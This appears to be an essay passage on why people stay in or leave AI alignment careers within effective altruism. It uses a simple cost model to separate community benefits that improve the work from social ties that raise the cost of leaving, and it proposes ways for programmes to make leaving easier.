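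Highly involved members of effective altruism leave less often than others, and social ties may be one reason. But keeping people is only an improvement if they are better off staying, or if their work is more useful there. Let A be the value to someone of staying in alignment, B the value of their best alternative, and k what they would lose by leaving, such as friends or a room in a shared house. They leave only if

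B > A + k

A good community can raise A by improving people's research or making the work more enjoyable. Someone who stays for that reason has made a sound choice. A community can also raise k, which keeps people who would prefer the alternative if leaving did not mean losing their friends. A survey of alumni would count both groups as retained.

The belonging exercise is aimed at people who make a different mistake and leave because they underestimate how well they fit in. A student who takes a lonely month as proof that they don't fit in may be wrong, and correcting that belief takes little effort. Cohort programmes may also help such people, but they can make it harder for others to admit that they would rather do something else. Strong social ties might delay their leaving, as guaranteed funding seems to have done for some doctoral students in the Mellon programme.

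It is unclear how often community ties keep people in alignment careers that don't suit them. The closure of the Berkeley office might offer a rough test, because it reduced daily contact for many people at once, for reasons unrelated to their own work. If ties had been keeping people in unsuitable careers, some regular users of the office should have left soon afterwards and been happier. If contact had been supporting good work, more should have struggled or left with regret. The FTX collapse a few months earlier complicates the comparison, because many of the same people may have lost funding.

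Programmes can lower k without losing the benefits of community. They could keep inviting fellows to events after they take other jobs, and let people stay in shared housing for a few months after their position ends. Mentors could treat a move to other work as an ordinary result of trying research. Some people would probably leave sooner, and the programme's retention figure would fall, but those who left would find it easier to come back.
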